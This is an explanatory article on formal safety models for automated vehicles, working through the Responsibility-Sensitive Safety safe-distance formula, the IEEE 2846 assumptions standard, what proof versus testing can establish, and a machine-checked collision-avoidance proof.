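# Verifying and validating formal safety models for automated vehicles: what proof can show and what needs testing

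## What a formal safety model claims

A formal safety model for automated vehicles is a set of equations and rules that defines when a driving situation is dangerous and how the vehicle must respond. Because the rules are mathematical, engineers can prove things about them, usually that a vehicle obeying the rules will not hit another vehicle as long as that vehicle stays within stated limits. The best-known model is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* for Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

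The models apply to vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driving. This definition is close to the wording of *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), a glossary entry from BSI, the British standards body. The entry takes its definition from J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. The 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete task, so adaptive cruise control on its own does not qualify. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains in a guide to J3016 that the driving task includes the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic but not strategic decisions, such as where to go. An ADS only has to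 work within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer intends it for, such as the streets of one city in dry weather.

### Why developers wanted a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that driving an ADS and counting its crashes is not a feasible way to show that it is safe, because the distances required are too great. They put the American record at about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. A developer who has covered that distance has only begun to show that the system is as safe as a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the public to demand much more of machines, so they set a target a thousand times stricter, one fatality per billion hours, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles.

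Even a clean record over such a distance would be weak evidence. Suppose a system causes a fatal accident once in N hours on average, and testers drive it for N hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it has at least an e⁻² chance, about 14 per cent, of finishing without one. For events this rare, the actual chance is about 37 per cent, so more than a third of the time the flawed system would have the same test record as one that never causes a fatal accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software, because the change might have introduced a new fault, and that a developer can accumulate miles on empty roads that don't test the system's judgement.

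The arithmetic is sound, but the figure of 30 billion miles depends on the factor of a thousand, which was chosen by analogy with airbags and aviation standards. Without that factor, the requirement is 30 million miles, which a thousand cars driving 30,000 miles a year each would cover in one year. The same fleet would need a thousand years to cover 30 billion. Restarting the count after every software change is also a harsh rule, since many changes leave most of a car's behaviour as it was. And Mobileye was promoting an alternative. Still, it is hard to dispute that mileage alone cannot establish a very low rate of very rare accidents, at least before the vehicles are on the road in large numbers.

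The obvious substitutes, simulation and fixed test scenes, also have problems. A simulator that reproduces the accident rate of one version of the driving software may still mislead about the next, if the new version behaves oddly and confuses human drivers in a way nobody thought to simulate. A car may pass a fixed catalogue of test scenes because its developers tuned it to the catalogue. Regulators still treat testing as central. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for ADS. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real-world trials that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft UN Regulation on the approval of such vehicles on 30 July, and it stands as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting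 parties object within six months. To be worth using alongside testing, a formal model therefore has to provide something that testing cannot.

### The rules of RSS

The designers of RSS accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, may be unable to avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it. They write that a rule against ever being in that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Their weaker goal is that the car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others.

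Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm someone. They tried to replace the vague word "reasonable" with numbers. They wanted the model to agree with how people interpret the law, to let the car drive briskly enough that it does not block traffic, and to let an engineer prove that a given car complies. The proof is the difficult part, because an action that looks harmless now might lead to an accident much later, and a rule that forced engineers to trace every such chain of events would be useless in practice.

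RSS also covers only part of what can go wrong. It addresses dangerous driving decisions made when all the car's parts are working. A failed brake controller or a software bug falls under functional safety, which the car industry addresses in the standard ISO 26262.

The informal core consists of five rules, worded much as a driving instructor might put them. Mobileye explains them on its website roughly as follows.

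1. *Do not hit the car in front.* Leave enough room to stop if it brakes suddenly.
2. *Do not cut in recklessly.* Keep a safe sideways distance, and recognise when another driver is failing to keep one.
3. *Right of way is given, not taken.* A car with priority must still give way to a driver who ignores that priority.
4. *Be cautious where visibility is limited.* Outside a school at drop-off time, a child may step out from behind a parked car.
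5. *If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.* If an object suddenly appears ahead, the car should swerve into the next lane, even across a lane line, provided the lane is clear.

Nobody can prove anything about rules worded like that, so they have to be restated mathematically. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model, describes how. For each kind of driving scenario, such as following a car in a single lane, engineers specify a condition that the car can check from present measurements and a matching control strategy. They then have to prove that if the condition holds now, following the strategy from now on leads to no collision. This lets the car assess future safety from current speeds and positions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds that the rules treat each vehicle as a black box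 bound by a contract, so the proof does not depend on how the driving software works.

The mathematics of RSS uses three main terms. The *safe distance* is the smallest gap from which the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle under examination, can still avoid a collision if the other vehicle stays within its limits. RSS has one safe distance along the lane and another across it. A situation is *dangerous* when both gaps are too small at once. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no lengthwise gap, but their situation is not dangerous while the sideways gap is wide enough. The *proper response* is what each car must do once the situation is dangerous, and it depends on which gap became too small last. If cars in the same lane have come too close, the one behind must brake; if cars side by side have drifted too close, both must stop moving towards each other.

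For a car following another, the proper response has two stages. During the response time, a fixed delay for noticing and reacting, the car behind may do anything except accelerate harder than a set maximum. After that, it must brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it may not set off again while the danger lasts. The formal definition is more lenient than Mobileye's website, which describes the car as braking as soon as the gap is too short, with no response time first. The car in front must not brake harder than its own set maximum.

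"Dangerous" here means that the car must act, and a car that has lost its safe distance usually will not crash. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating hard test scenes for automated vehicles, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative, which suits a safety guarantee but makes them a poor guide to where actual danger begins. It adds that steering can sometimes prevent a collision when braking alone no longer can.

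### The safe distance between two cars

The simplest case is two cars in one lane, both driving forwards. The worst that the lead vehicle may do is brake as hard as the model allows until it stands still. The worst that the ego vehicle may do is to be accelerating when this happens, carry on accelerating for the whole response time, and then brake only as hard as it must. The safe distance is the gap that just absorbs this combination. Write v for the speed of the ego vehicle, u for the speed of the lead vehicle and ρ for the response time. Let a be the ego vehicle's greatest acceleration during the response time, b the least braking it applies afterwards, and B the hardest braking of the lead vehicle. Then the safe distance d is

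d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

and if the right-hand side comes out negative, d is zero.

The terms vρ and ½aρ² together give the distance the ego vehicle travels before it starts to brake. By then its speed has risen to v + aρ, and the next term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term, the lead vehicle's stopping distance, is subtracted because the lead vehicle also moves forward while it brakes.

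In this example, both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s. The ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.3 g during that time and then brakes at no less than 0.6 g, where g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²). The lead vehicle brakes at no more than 1 g. These are round numbers for illustration. It is hard to decide where real ones should come from.

| Term | What it measures | Distance |
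|---|---|---|
| vρ | Ego vehicle's travel during the response time at its original speed | 12.5 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel from accelerating in that time | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)² / (2b) | Ego vehicle's braking distance, from 26.5 m/s | 59.5 m |
| u² / (2B) | Lead vehicle's braking distance, subtracted | −31.9 m |
| d | Safe distance | 40.5 m |

At 25 m/s the ego vehicle covers the 40.5 m gap in 1.6 s. The two-second rule that many learner drivers memorise gives 50 m, so RSS with these numbers lets the car follow somewhat more closely than a cautious human would. The gap is the 72.4 m that the ego vehicle needs to stop, minus the 31.9 m that the lead vehicle is assumed to travel while stopping. That 31.9 m depends entirely on the lead vehicle's speed and its assumed braking of 1 g.

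RSS has rivals that follow the same plan. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents Nvidia's model as a guarantee that a vehicle does not contribute to an unsafe situation. The model gives every road user a safety procedure and, according to *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020), makes road users repel each other when two procedures are about to overlap. Nvidia sees an advantage in the method's ability to handle places such as car parks, where it is unclear which direction is "sideways". Mobileye saw less of a difference, and its reply, *Innovation Requires Originality*, all but accused Nvidia of imitation. Reachable-set methods work out the positions that vehicles could reach within given bounds and look for a manoeuvre that stays clear of them, so they can use steering as readily as braking. *Driving-Policy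 Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares a safeguard of this type with one that brakes on the RSS formula.

### Two claims about 40.5 metres

The guarantee in each of these models holds only under certain conditions, and much confusion about what such a model proves comes from overlooking them. In RSS the conditions are set by the response time, the acceleration and the two braking rates. These are *parameters*, quantities in the model whose values someone must choose. The lead vehicle's braking limit of 1 g is also an *assumption*, a bound on what another road user will do. The developer can build and measure the ego vehicle with the other three values in mind, but does not control the brakes of the car in front.

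*Verification* means checking that a model or system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specification, including its assumptions and values, fits the real world and the intended use. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) report a computer-checked proof of part of RSS. They write that one still has to ask whether the model represents useful real driving and whether the software in the car is faithful to the model. The first question is a matter of validation, and the second is a matter of verifying the vehicle's software.

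The claim that 40.5 m is enough if the bounds hold is mathematical. It follows from the laws of motion, so traffic data can't refute or strengthen it. Whether the bounds hold on this road is an empirical question about tyres, brakes, weather and drivers. They may hold on one road but not the next, or in July but not in January, so checking them requires observation as well as proof.

Suppose the lead vehicle has racing tyres and brakes at 1.2 g. It stops in 26.5 m instead of the 31.9 m used in the formula. If the ego vehicle started from a gap of exactly 40.5 m and responded only as well as the model requires, it would need another 5.3 m to stop and would hit the stationary car at about 8 m/s, or 28 km/h. The theorem would still be true, because it doesn't cover a lead vehicle braking at 1.2 g. But the assumption about the lead vehicle's braking would be false, so the model would not be valid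 for that stretch of road.

The example is realistic. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, observe that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, but that this limit is probably not universal on public roads because some owners fit better brakes and stickier tyres. They conclude that such an assumption may be true most of the time but not always. The bounds on the ego vehicle can also fail. Overheated or wet brakes reduce its stopping power, and it cannot brake at 0.6 g on an icy hill. A set of values can be valid only for stated conditions, which is one reason the ODD matters so much to a formal model.

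Worst-case assumptions about other road users are less likely to fail, but they restrict how the vehicle can drive. If the model assumed that the lead vehicle could stop instantly, the last term of the formula would vanish and the safe distance would rise to 72.4 m, a time gap of 2.9 s. That assumption could hardly fail unless the lead vehicle reversed or was knocked backwards, but on a busy road other drivers would keep filling the gap and the ego vehicle would keep dropping back. The system would have less of what Koopman and colleagues call *permissiveness*, which is how free it is to operate without violating its safety constraints. The parameter values have to be chosen, because the mathematics does not determine them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, says that the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness"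 and that developers can tune them to what a society expects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have regulators decide the values, and the standard IEEE 2846 addresses which assumptions a model has to state.

Another objection to RSS would apply even if every bound held. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) argues that the model is meant mainly to exclude responsibility, not to show that unreasonable risk is absent. In the crash at 1.2 g, the lead driver is responsible under RSS because he braked harder than the model allows, while the ego vehicle did everything the rules required. Hasuo counts this clear line of liability among the model's main practical uses, and it surely is one for a manufacturer worried about lawsuits. But the UN rules ask manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and regardless of who is to blame, that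 risk depends on how often lead vehicles brake at 1.2 g.

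## Sorting the claims: what IEEE 2846 asks for

The standard IEEE 2846 covers assumptions such as the 1 g limit on the lead vehicle's braking. For common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about how other road users behave, and it leaves the numbers to developers and regulators. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards, issued it in 2022, though the project had begun with a much larger aim.

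### From a safety model to a list of assumptions

Intel, which had bought Mobileye in 2017, announced the project in December 2019. *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019) promised a mathematical model of safe decisions that engineers could verify formally and local governments could adjust, along with a test methodology and tools to check whether a vehicle conformed. Intel offered RSS as the starting point, and the first version was to appear within a year. The chair was Jack Weast, the Intel engineer who wrote the 2019 paper on braking assumptions with Koopman and Osyk.

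The plan began to change at the group's first meeting, on 30 January 2020. According to the minutes (IEEE, 2020), Intel presented RSS and declared patents on it, and Nvidia presented its Safety Force Field and declared pending patents on it. The minutes then record a proposal to agree on reasonable assumptions and parameters outside any particular formal model, since nearly all such models need them. Several members also took on narrowing the project's scope. The minutes do not link the patents to this change of direction, but Nvidia is unlikely to have welcomed a standard built on Intel's patented model.

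By the summer the group had rewritten its scope. IEEE's *March – June 2020 Status Report* (2020) lists a minimum set of assumptions, methods for verifying conformance, and one example model that conforms. Later drafts weakened the second and third items. In an overview of the draft dated 18 January 2022, IEEE (2022) replaces the example model with examples of how a developer might use the assumptions. The verification methods in that draft only "help verify" whether a model considers those assumptions, and they have no pass/fail criteria. The group had also dropped the idea of agreeing on parameters, so the standard names the quantities that need a bound but gives no values for them. According to IEEE's record of the standard (2022), it was approved on 24 March 2022 and published on 22 April.

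An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE's *Overview of 2023 Projects* (2023) also included plans for scenarios with merging lanes and guidelines for combining simple scenarios into complex ones, all due by early 2024. The work took about two years longer. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists the amendment as an approved draft, already on sale, with the final version due in the summer. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for the bounds.

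### The bounds in two scenarios

The standard applies to any *safety-related model*, meaning a representation of safety-relevant driving behaviour that rests on assumptions about what other road users may reasonably be expected to do. The model can be a mathematical equation or a set of conceptual rules. RSS qualifies, and so would driving rules written in plain English, even if nobody could prove anything about them.

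An assumption must concern behaviour that is *reasonably foreseeable*, which the standard defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The second condition is empirical. A car with racing tyres can brake at 1.2 g, but whether other drivers should foresee it depends on how common such cars are and how often their drivers brake that hard. The definition sets no threshold for the rate, so two engineers with the same traffic data could disagree about whether braking at 1.2 g is reasonably foreseeable.

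To decide which quantities need a bound, the working group went through each scenario and, for every type of road user in it, considered the quantities that describe movement, such as speed, acceleration, braking and heading. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains that a quantity needs a bound if it could bring the road user closer to the ego vehicle. Sideways acceleration needs a bound for a cyclist alongside, who may end up in the ego vehicle's path, but not for a car straight ahead in the same lane.

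The overview covers seven scenarios, including oncoming traffic and junctions where a bus or a hedge hides other road users. It presents them as building blocks rather than a complete catalogue. The simplest is driving behind another road user with nobody following. The table below includes a more demanding one, a pedestrian crossing the road. The entries for that scenario combine the overview's sample of bounds with the fuller list for crossings away from a crosswalk, which Certad and colleagues drew from the published standard.

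| Quantity to bound | Road user ahead | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking | Yes | Yes |
| Weakest braking | – | Yes |
| Highest speed | – | Yes |
| Greatest acceleration | – | Yes |
| Fastest change of heading | – | Yes |
| Greatest side-to-side drift | – | Yes |
| Longest response time | – | Yes |

In the scenario where the ego vehicle follows another road user, the single bound applies whether that road user is a pedestrian, a cyclist, another vulnerable road user or a vehicle. This bound corresponds to B in the RSS formula. IEEE 2846 sets no requirements for the other three parameters, which all describe the ego vehicle, although all 72.4 m of its stopping distance depends on them.

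If another vehicle is following the ego vehicle, the standard adds bounds on the follower's acceleration, braking and response time. The braking bound is a minimum because a follower is dangerous if it brakes too gently, whereas a lead vehicle is dangerous if it brakes too hard. The standard also includes a minimum braking bound for pedestrians, since a person who cannot stop at the kerb will enter the road.

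The standard leaves out the values, and the safe distance depends heavily on them. The overview found only two comparable figures in regulation at the time. A UN rule on automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule allowed developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². With the German figure, the safe distance in the example rises from 40.5 m to 41.1 m. Certad and colleagues applied the standard's method to drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking was 2.01 m/s². At 25 m/s, that value would make the RSS safe distance zero.

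Developers should not apply a campus figure to a 90 km/h road, and Certad and colleagues do not suggest it. A developer who did so would still have bounded the right quantity. An assessor could object that harder braking is reasonably foreseeable on such a road, but would have to find the evidence elsewhere because the standard gives no number for comparison.

Pedestrians are harder still, because their reported speeds vary so widely. The overview quotes some walking and running speeds from a literature review that the working group published alongside the standard. The average at crosswalks without signals was 1.5 m/s. One source reported a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing a junction illegally, and others gave 12.4 m/s for running, which is about the peak speed of an Olympic sprinter. A person crosses a lane 3.5 m wide in 2.3 s at 1.5 m/s, but in less than 0.3 s at 12.4 m/s, which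 is shorter than the response time in the car-following example. A vehicle designed to allow for the higher speed would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

### Inspecting the model and validating it

Besides the assumptions, the standard describes *attributes*, which are features that a good safety-related model tends to have. The working group's public account of them is the January 2022 overview. It describes the draft in its final ballot, so the wording may differ from the text that IEEE published three months later.

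The overview sorts the attributes by how a developer can demonstrate them. Someone who has only the written model can check the following by *inspection*. The model

- incorporates the laws of physics
- accommodates acceptable risk
- supports reasonably foreseeable scenarios, including those with hidden road users
- incorporates assumptions
- supports priorities among safety objectives
- defines a hazardous situation
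- defines proper responses
- supports emergency manoeuvres
- distinguishes the road user who starts a conflict from the one who responds
- focuses on the control of motion.

Four more attributes need *validation*, which means evidence from outside the model. The model must be supported by empirical evidence and industry best practice, enable the vehicle to navigate safely, account for people who break traffic rules, and support regional differences in behaviour.

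RSS illustrates this division. An assessor could confirm from the documents alone that its formula follows the laws of motion and that it defines both a dangerous situation and a proper response. The assessor could not learn from them whether drivers in Naples brake as a set of values chosen in Munich assumes, or whether other cars will keep cutting into a gap of 40.5 m.

For several attributes, an assessor has to check both whether the model contains the feature and whether the feature is adequate in practice. Inspection can show that a model has a setting for acceptable risk, but not whether the public accepts the risk at that setting. RSS has a rule for drivers who ignore another car's priority, but only testing in traffic can show how well the rule handles them. Foreseeable scenarios are on the inspection list, even though the standard's definition of foreseeability depends on a rate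 of occurrence.

A more serious omission is that neither list includes a proof of safety, which would be a theorem connecting the hazard to the response. The standard instead includes proof among the methods of checking. Without such a theorem, a model could call a situation hazardous when the following distance falls below 5 m and prescribe gentle braking as the proper response. An inspector would find a defined hazard and a defined response, but at 25 m/s the vehicle would still run into a lead vehicle that braked hard.

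According to IEEE's web page for the working group, the minimum set of assumptions in IEEE 2846 is *normative* (mandatory), while the attributes and the methods of checking are *informative* (explanatory). A developer can therefore conform to the standard using a model that lacks several of the fourteen attributes.

The attributes also should not be treated as a neutral measure, because the group compiled them by reviewing models that its members and others had contributed. These included RSS, the Safety Force Field and Rulebooks (which ranks driving rules by priority), so it is unsurprising that RSS does well on the list. IEEE's *July – December 2020 Status Report* (2021) notes that all the models under review used formal methods, and that the attributes might be different for models based on machine learning.

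### What the seven methods can establish

The overview lists seven methods of checking: systematic process, safety-by-design architecture, formal methods, robustness analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and public-road testing. Officially, they are meant only to verify and validate that a safety-related model uses the minimum set of assumptions. In the car-following example, most of them can show more than that, but each leaves out something important.

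A *systematic process* is a documented way of developing a system, such as the one in ISO 26262. Its records can show that engineers considered the lead vehicle's braking, who chose 1 g, and why. This helps crash investigators, who need to know whether anyone thought about the problem. But a careful team can follow every step and still work from unrepresentative data, so the records cannot show that 1 g was a good choice.

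With a *safety-by-design architecture*, the developer follows an accepted plan for arranging the system's parts. In the overview's example, one component plans the vehicle's path and another checks the plan against the assumptions of the safety model. The design documents establish that the model is used in the vehicle's decisions, but not that the checker receives correct information. If the planner and the checker share a radar that has missed a motorcycle, both will approve the same bad path. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that RSS assumes a system that never malfunctions and sensors that detect every road user, and it adds separate monitoring for malfunctions.

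*Formal methods* can settle the mathematical claim about the 40.5 m, and a proof also covers combinations of speed and timing that testers might not think of. IEEE's *Example Applications of IEEE Std 2846-2022 to Formal Safety-Related Models* (2023), a white paper on how existing models use the assumptions, credits formal models with "transparency and certainty" because engineers can verify them. The white paper covers three models, according to IEEE's *February 2024 Status Report* (2024). But formal methods cannot establish the 1 g, because it is an input to the proof. Hasuo writes that ensuring future safety is impossible without suitable assumptions about other vehicles.

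A *robustness analysis* examines how much the result changes when an input or an assumption is wrong. If the lead vehicle brakes 10 per cent harder than the model allows, the ego vehicle needs another 2.9 m. If the ego vehicle's own brakes are 10 per cent weaker than the model requires, it needs another 6.6 m. The error in the ego vehicle's braking has more than twice the effect in this example, but of these two quantities, IEEE 2846 requires a bound only on the lead vehicle's braking. The analysis shows which errors would have the largest effect, but not how likely they are.

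*Simulation* lets testers run the driving software through very many cases. An annex to the standard suggests how to generate them. Testers start from one of the standard's scenarios, use the bounds to set a range for each quantity, discard physically impossible combinations and then pick values for individual tests. This efficiently finds situations within the bounds where the vehicle responds badly. But if the bound on braking is 1 g, no test will exceed 1 g. A simulation built from the model's assumptions therefore cannot reveal that they are too weak. Testers have to go outside the bounds deliberately to find out what happens at 1.2 g.

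On a *closed course*, testers can measure whether a real vehicle with real tyres responds within 0.5 s and then brakes at 0.6 g, wet or dry. The other road users are usually props that follow a script, so the tests provide little evidence about how people behave. The script may also be too easy. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* notes that a standard test with a child stepping out from behind a parked vehicle moves the child dummy at 5 km/h, although young children can run twice as fast. An automated vehicle may also slow down by itself, so testers must time the dummy to the vehicle's actual speed or the two may never meet. According to *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, established consumer test protocols exist only for some driver-assistance and active-safety technologies, at Levels 0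 to 2. Waymo operates automated vehicles and has an interest in how others test them.

*Public-road testing* is the only one of the seven methods in which ordinary drivers brake. It can refute an assumption, since a single reliable recording of a 1.2 g stop proves that 1 g is not a universal limit, but it is much worse at confirming one. A fleet may drive for months without meeting a car on racing tyres, but that is weak evidence about rare hard braking, just as a clean record is weak evidence about rare fatal accidents.

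### What conformity leaves open

A developer who conforms to IEEE 2846 has considered certain bounds on the behaviour of other road users. The standard's scope statement excludes errors of perception and prediction, which can be as dangerous as a false assumption. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 23 m/s and the ego vehicle's sensors measure its speed as 25 m/s, the RSS formula will give 40.5 m when the correct distance is 45.4 m. The shortfall of 4.9 m is nearly as large as the one caused by the lead vehicle with racing tyres, although here the lead driver has done nothing unusual.

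The scope statement also says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the January 2022 overview, which claimed that other standards only ensure best practice and that IEEE 2846 alone "provides a framework for acceptable risk". The standard lists quantities without giving values for them, so it cannot be used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. At most, it makes developers state their assumptions for someone else to judge.

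*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) observes that IEEE 2846 also does not explain how the ODD, or the vehicle's own intended behaviour, should affect the assumptions. A motorway and a school street may need different bounds on the same quantity, and the developer has to work out the difference. IEEE 2846 deals with what other road users may do, while *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes to specify what they may reasonably expect from the automated vehicle. For example, a driver behind an ADS makes assumptions about how it will brake.

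Li, Fiaschi and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (October 2026). They see the standard as a step towards covering how vehicles interact, but object that it does not prescribe how to assess conformity or how the ego vehicle should behave, and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles will be safe when they meet.

The car-following example shows how that could happen. Suppose one developer assumes that lead vehicles brake at no more than 0.8 g. With the other values unchanged, its car keeps a gap of 32.6 m at 25 m/s. Another company's automated vehicle, driving ahead of it, brakes at 1 g because a child has run into the road. The car behind responds exactly as its model requires and hits the stationary vehicle at almost 10 m/s, or 35 km/h. Both developers have considered the bound that the standard lists for their situation.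 The first developer's value was too low, but the standard specifies no figure, and it does not require the second developer to keep its braking within anyone else's assumption.

The 2019 plan might have prevented this particular crash. RSS also applies to the lead vehicle, so the two cars would have been compatible if a regulator had set one braking limit for both. The drawback is that few people would want a limit that keeps a car from braking at full strength for a child.

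Weast explained the narrower scope in an interview for Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. He said some people in the industry had insisted on perfect safety, which might mean driving at 5 mph or not at all, and that no automated vehicle would ever ship under that requirement. The group therefore looked for assumptions that companies could share, and Weast described the result as "a minimum bar and baseline" on which governments could build rules to suit local conditions. In *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, a talk given during the drafting, Weast (2020) had argued that industry and government must agree on which assumptions are reasonable. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* goes further, arguing that such decisions are beyond the competence of individual developers and need a broad public consensus.

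These are good reasons for rejecting worst-case assumptions and for letting values differ between countries, but they do not explain the lack of an assessment procedure. Without fixing any values, the group could have specified how an assessor should check that a model uses every required bound and what evidence must accompany each value. The group knew that work remained. IEEE's *June 2022 Status Report* (2022) lists proposals for guidelines on validating assumptions and for a project on how an ADS should respond to other road users. IEEE 3321-2024 took up the validation of assumptions, but the amendment, like the original standard, prescribes no on-road behaviour for an ADS.

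A different set of companies would now write any further standard. In May 2026 the group had eight voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Intel or Mobileye. It invited proposals for new projects at a workshop in July, but in December IEEE's record still listed none in progress.

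## Proving that the model prevents collisions

IEEE 2846 does not require a proof of safety, but RSS has one. For a single lane, the theorem is that the ego vehicle never runs into the lead vehicle if it starts at least the safe distance behind and both stay within their limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this on paper. Strauss and Mitsch later proved it in KeYmaera X, theorem-proving software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. KeYmaera X handles hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while quantities such as speed change continuously.

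### A program that allows every permitted way of driving

Strauss and Mitsch describe the two cars with a short program that repeats a loop. If the gap is at least the safe distance at the start of a round, each car may choose any acceleration up to a or any braking up to B. If the gap is shorter, the proper response requires the ego vehicle to brake at b or harder or stay stopped, and the lead vehicle still brakes no harder than B. Both cars then move with the chosen accelerations for any length of time up to ρ, without going backwards, and the loop starts again.

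The program allows a car to take any permitted acceleration. The theorem covers all possible runs, so a single proof applies to every controller that chooses among these accelerations, whether cautious or aggressive, over any number of rounds. If a developer later shows that a particular piece of software chooses only permitted accelerations, the theorem applies to that software too.

In this program, ρ is the longest time between two decisions, and each decision takes effect at once. As in the RSS formula, the worst case is that the gap is only just safe, the ego vehicle accelerates, and the next check is half a second away. In a real car, the interval between checks, the computing time and the brake delay must all fit into that half second.

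### Why the stopping points stay in order

The loop can run for ever, so nobody can check its rounds one by one. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true through every round. Let x be the position of the ego vehicle's front bumper and y the position of the lead vehicle's rear bumper. The invariant has two parts:

x ≤ y

x + v²/(2b) ≤ y + u²/(2B)

The upper line puts the ego vehicle behind the lead vehicle. The lower line compares stopping points. Its left side is where the ego vehicle would come to rest if it braked at b from now on, and its right side is where the lead vehicle would come to rest if it braked at B. (The paper prints the ego vehicle's speed in both fractions, but the calculation in its appendix needs the lead vehicle's speed on the right.)

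In the car-following example, the ego vehicle is at 0 m and the lead vehicle is at 40.5 m, both driving at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle's stopping point is 53.1 m and the lead vehicle's is 72.4 m, so the invariant holds with 19.3 m to spare. The ego vehicle can use up that margin before it has to brake.

The lead vehicle's stopping point can never move backwards. If the lead vehicle brakes at exactly B, the point stays where it is. If it brakes more gently, coasts or accelerates, the point moves forwards. For a lead vehicle with speed u and acceleration β, the stopping point moves at u(1 + β/B), which cannot be negative while β is at least −B.

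During free driving, the ego vehicle's stopping point may advance. It advances furthest if the vehicle accelerates at rate a throughout ρ. By the end of ρ, the ego vehicle has covered 12.9 m and reached 26.5 m/s. It needs another 59.5 m to stop, so its stopping point is at 72.4 m. The lead vehicle's stopping point is also at 72.4 m, because the safe-distance formula gives the gap at which the two points coincide in the worst case. With gentler acceleration or an earlier check, the ego vehicle's stopping point falls short of 72.4 m. Free driving from a safe gap therefore preserves the second part of the invariant.

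Once the proper response begins, the ego vehicle's stopping point cannot move forward. Its velocity is v(1 + α/b), where α is the ego vehicle's acceleration. This velocity is zero if the car brakes at exactly b and negative if it brakes harder. Because the other vehicle's stopping point cannot move backward, the two points stay in the same order.

The proof must also show that the cars stay apart on the way to their stopping points. Suppose the ego vehicle caught up with the lead vehicle while moving. At the moment of contact, x equals y and the ego vehicle is at least as fast as the lead vehicle. If b is smaller than B, the ego vehicle also has the weaker assumed braking, so its stopping distance is longer and its stopping point lies beyond the lead vehicle's, which the invariant rules out. The cars can therefore touch only when both have stopped, and Strauss and Mitsch count bumpers that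 just touch as safe.

Although a computer can in principle settle arithmetic of this kind without help, Strauss and Mitsch found the free-driving case too complicated for KeYmaera X to finish in a reasonable time. They had to supply intermediate steps that match each part of the cars' motion with a term in the safe-distance formula. The proper-response case was easier, and KeYmaera X proved it automatically.

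### Why no shorter distance is enough

Proving that the formula prevents collisions does not show that its safe distance is as short as it can be, because a distance of a kilometre would also prevent them. Strauss and Mitsch therefore also proved that if the cars start with any gap smaller than the safe distance, the rules allow a run that ends in a collision.

One run that ends in a collision for each such gap was enough to prove this. In that run, the ego vehicle accelerates at *a* for the whole response time while the lead vehicle brakes at *B*, and then the ego vehicle brakes at exactly *b* until both cars have stopped. In the example, if the gap is 10 cm shorter than the safe distance, the ego vehicle hits the stationary lead vehicle at about 1 m/s. If the gap is 10 m shorter, it hits at almost 11 m/s, or 39 km/h.

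The theorem shows that the formula contains no hidden safety margin. A developer who wants one, perhaps to allow for sensor errors, has to choose more cautious parameter values or explicitly add to the distance. But a gap shorter than the formula's distance only means that the cars could collide if both behaved in the worst way the model permits.

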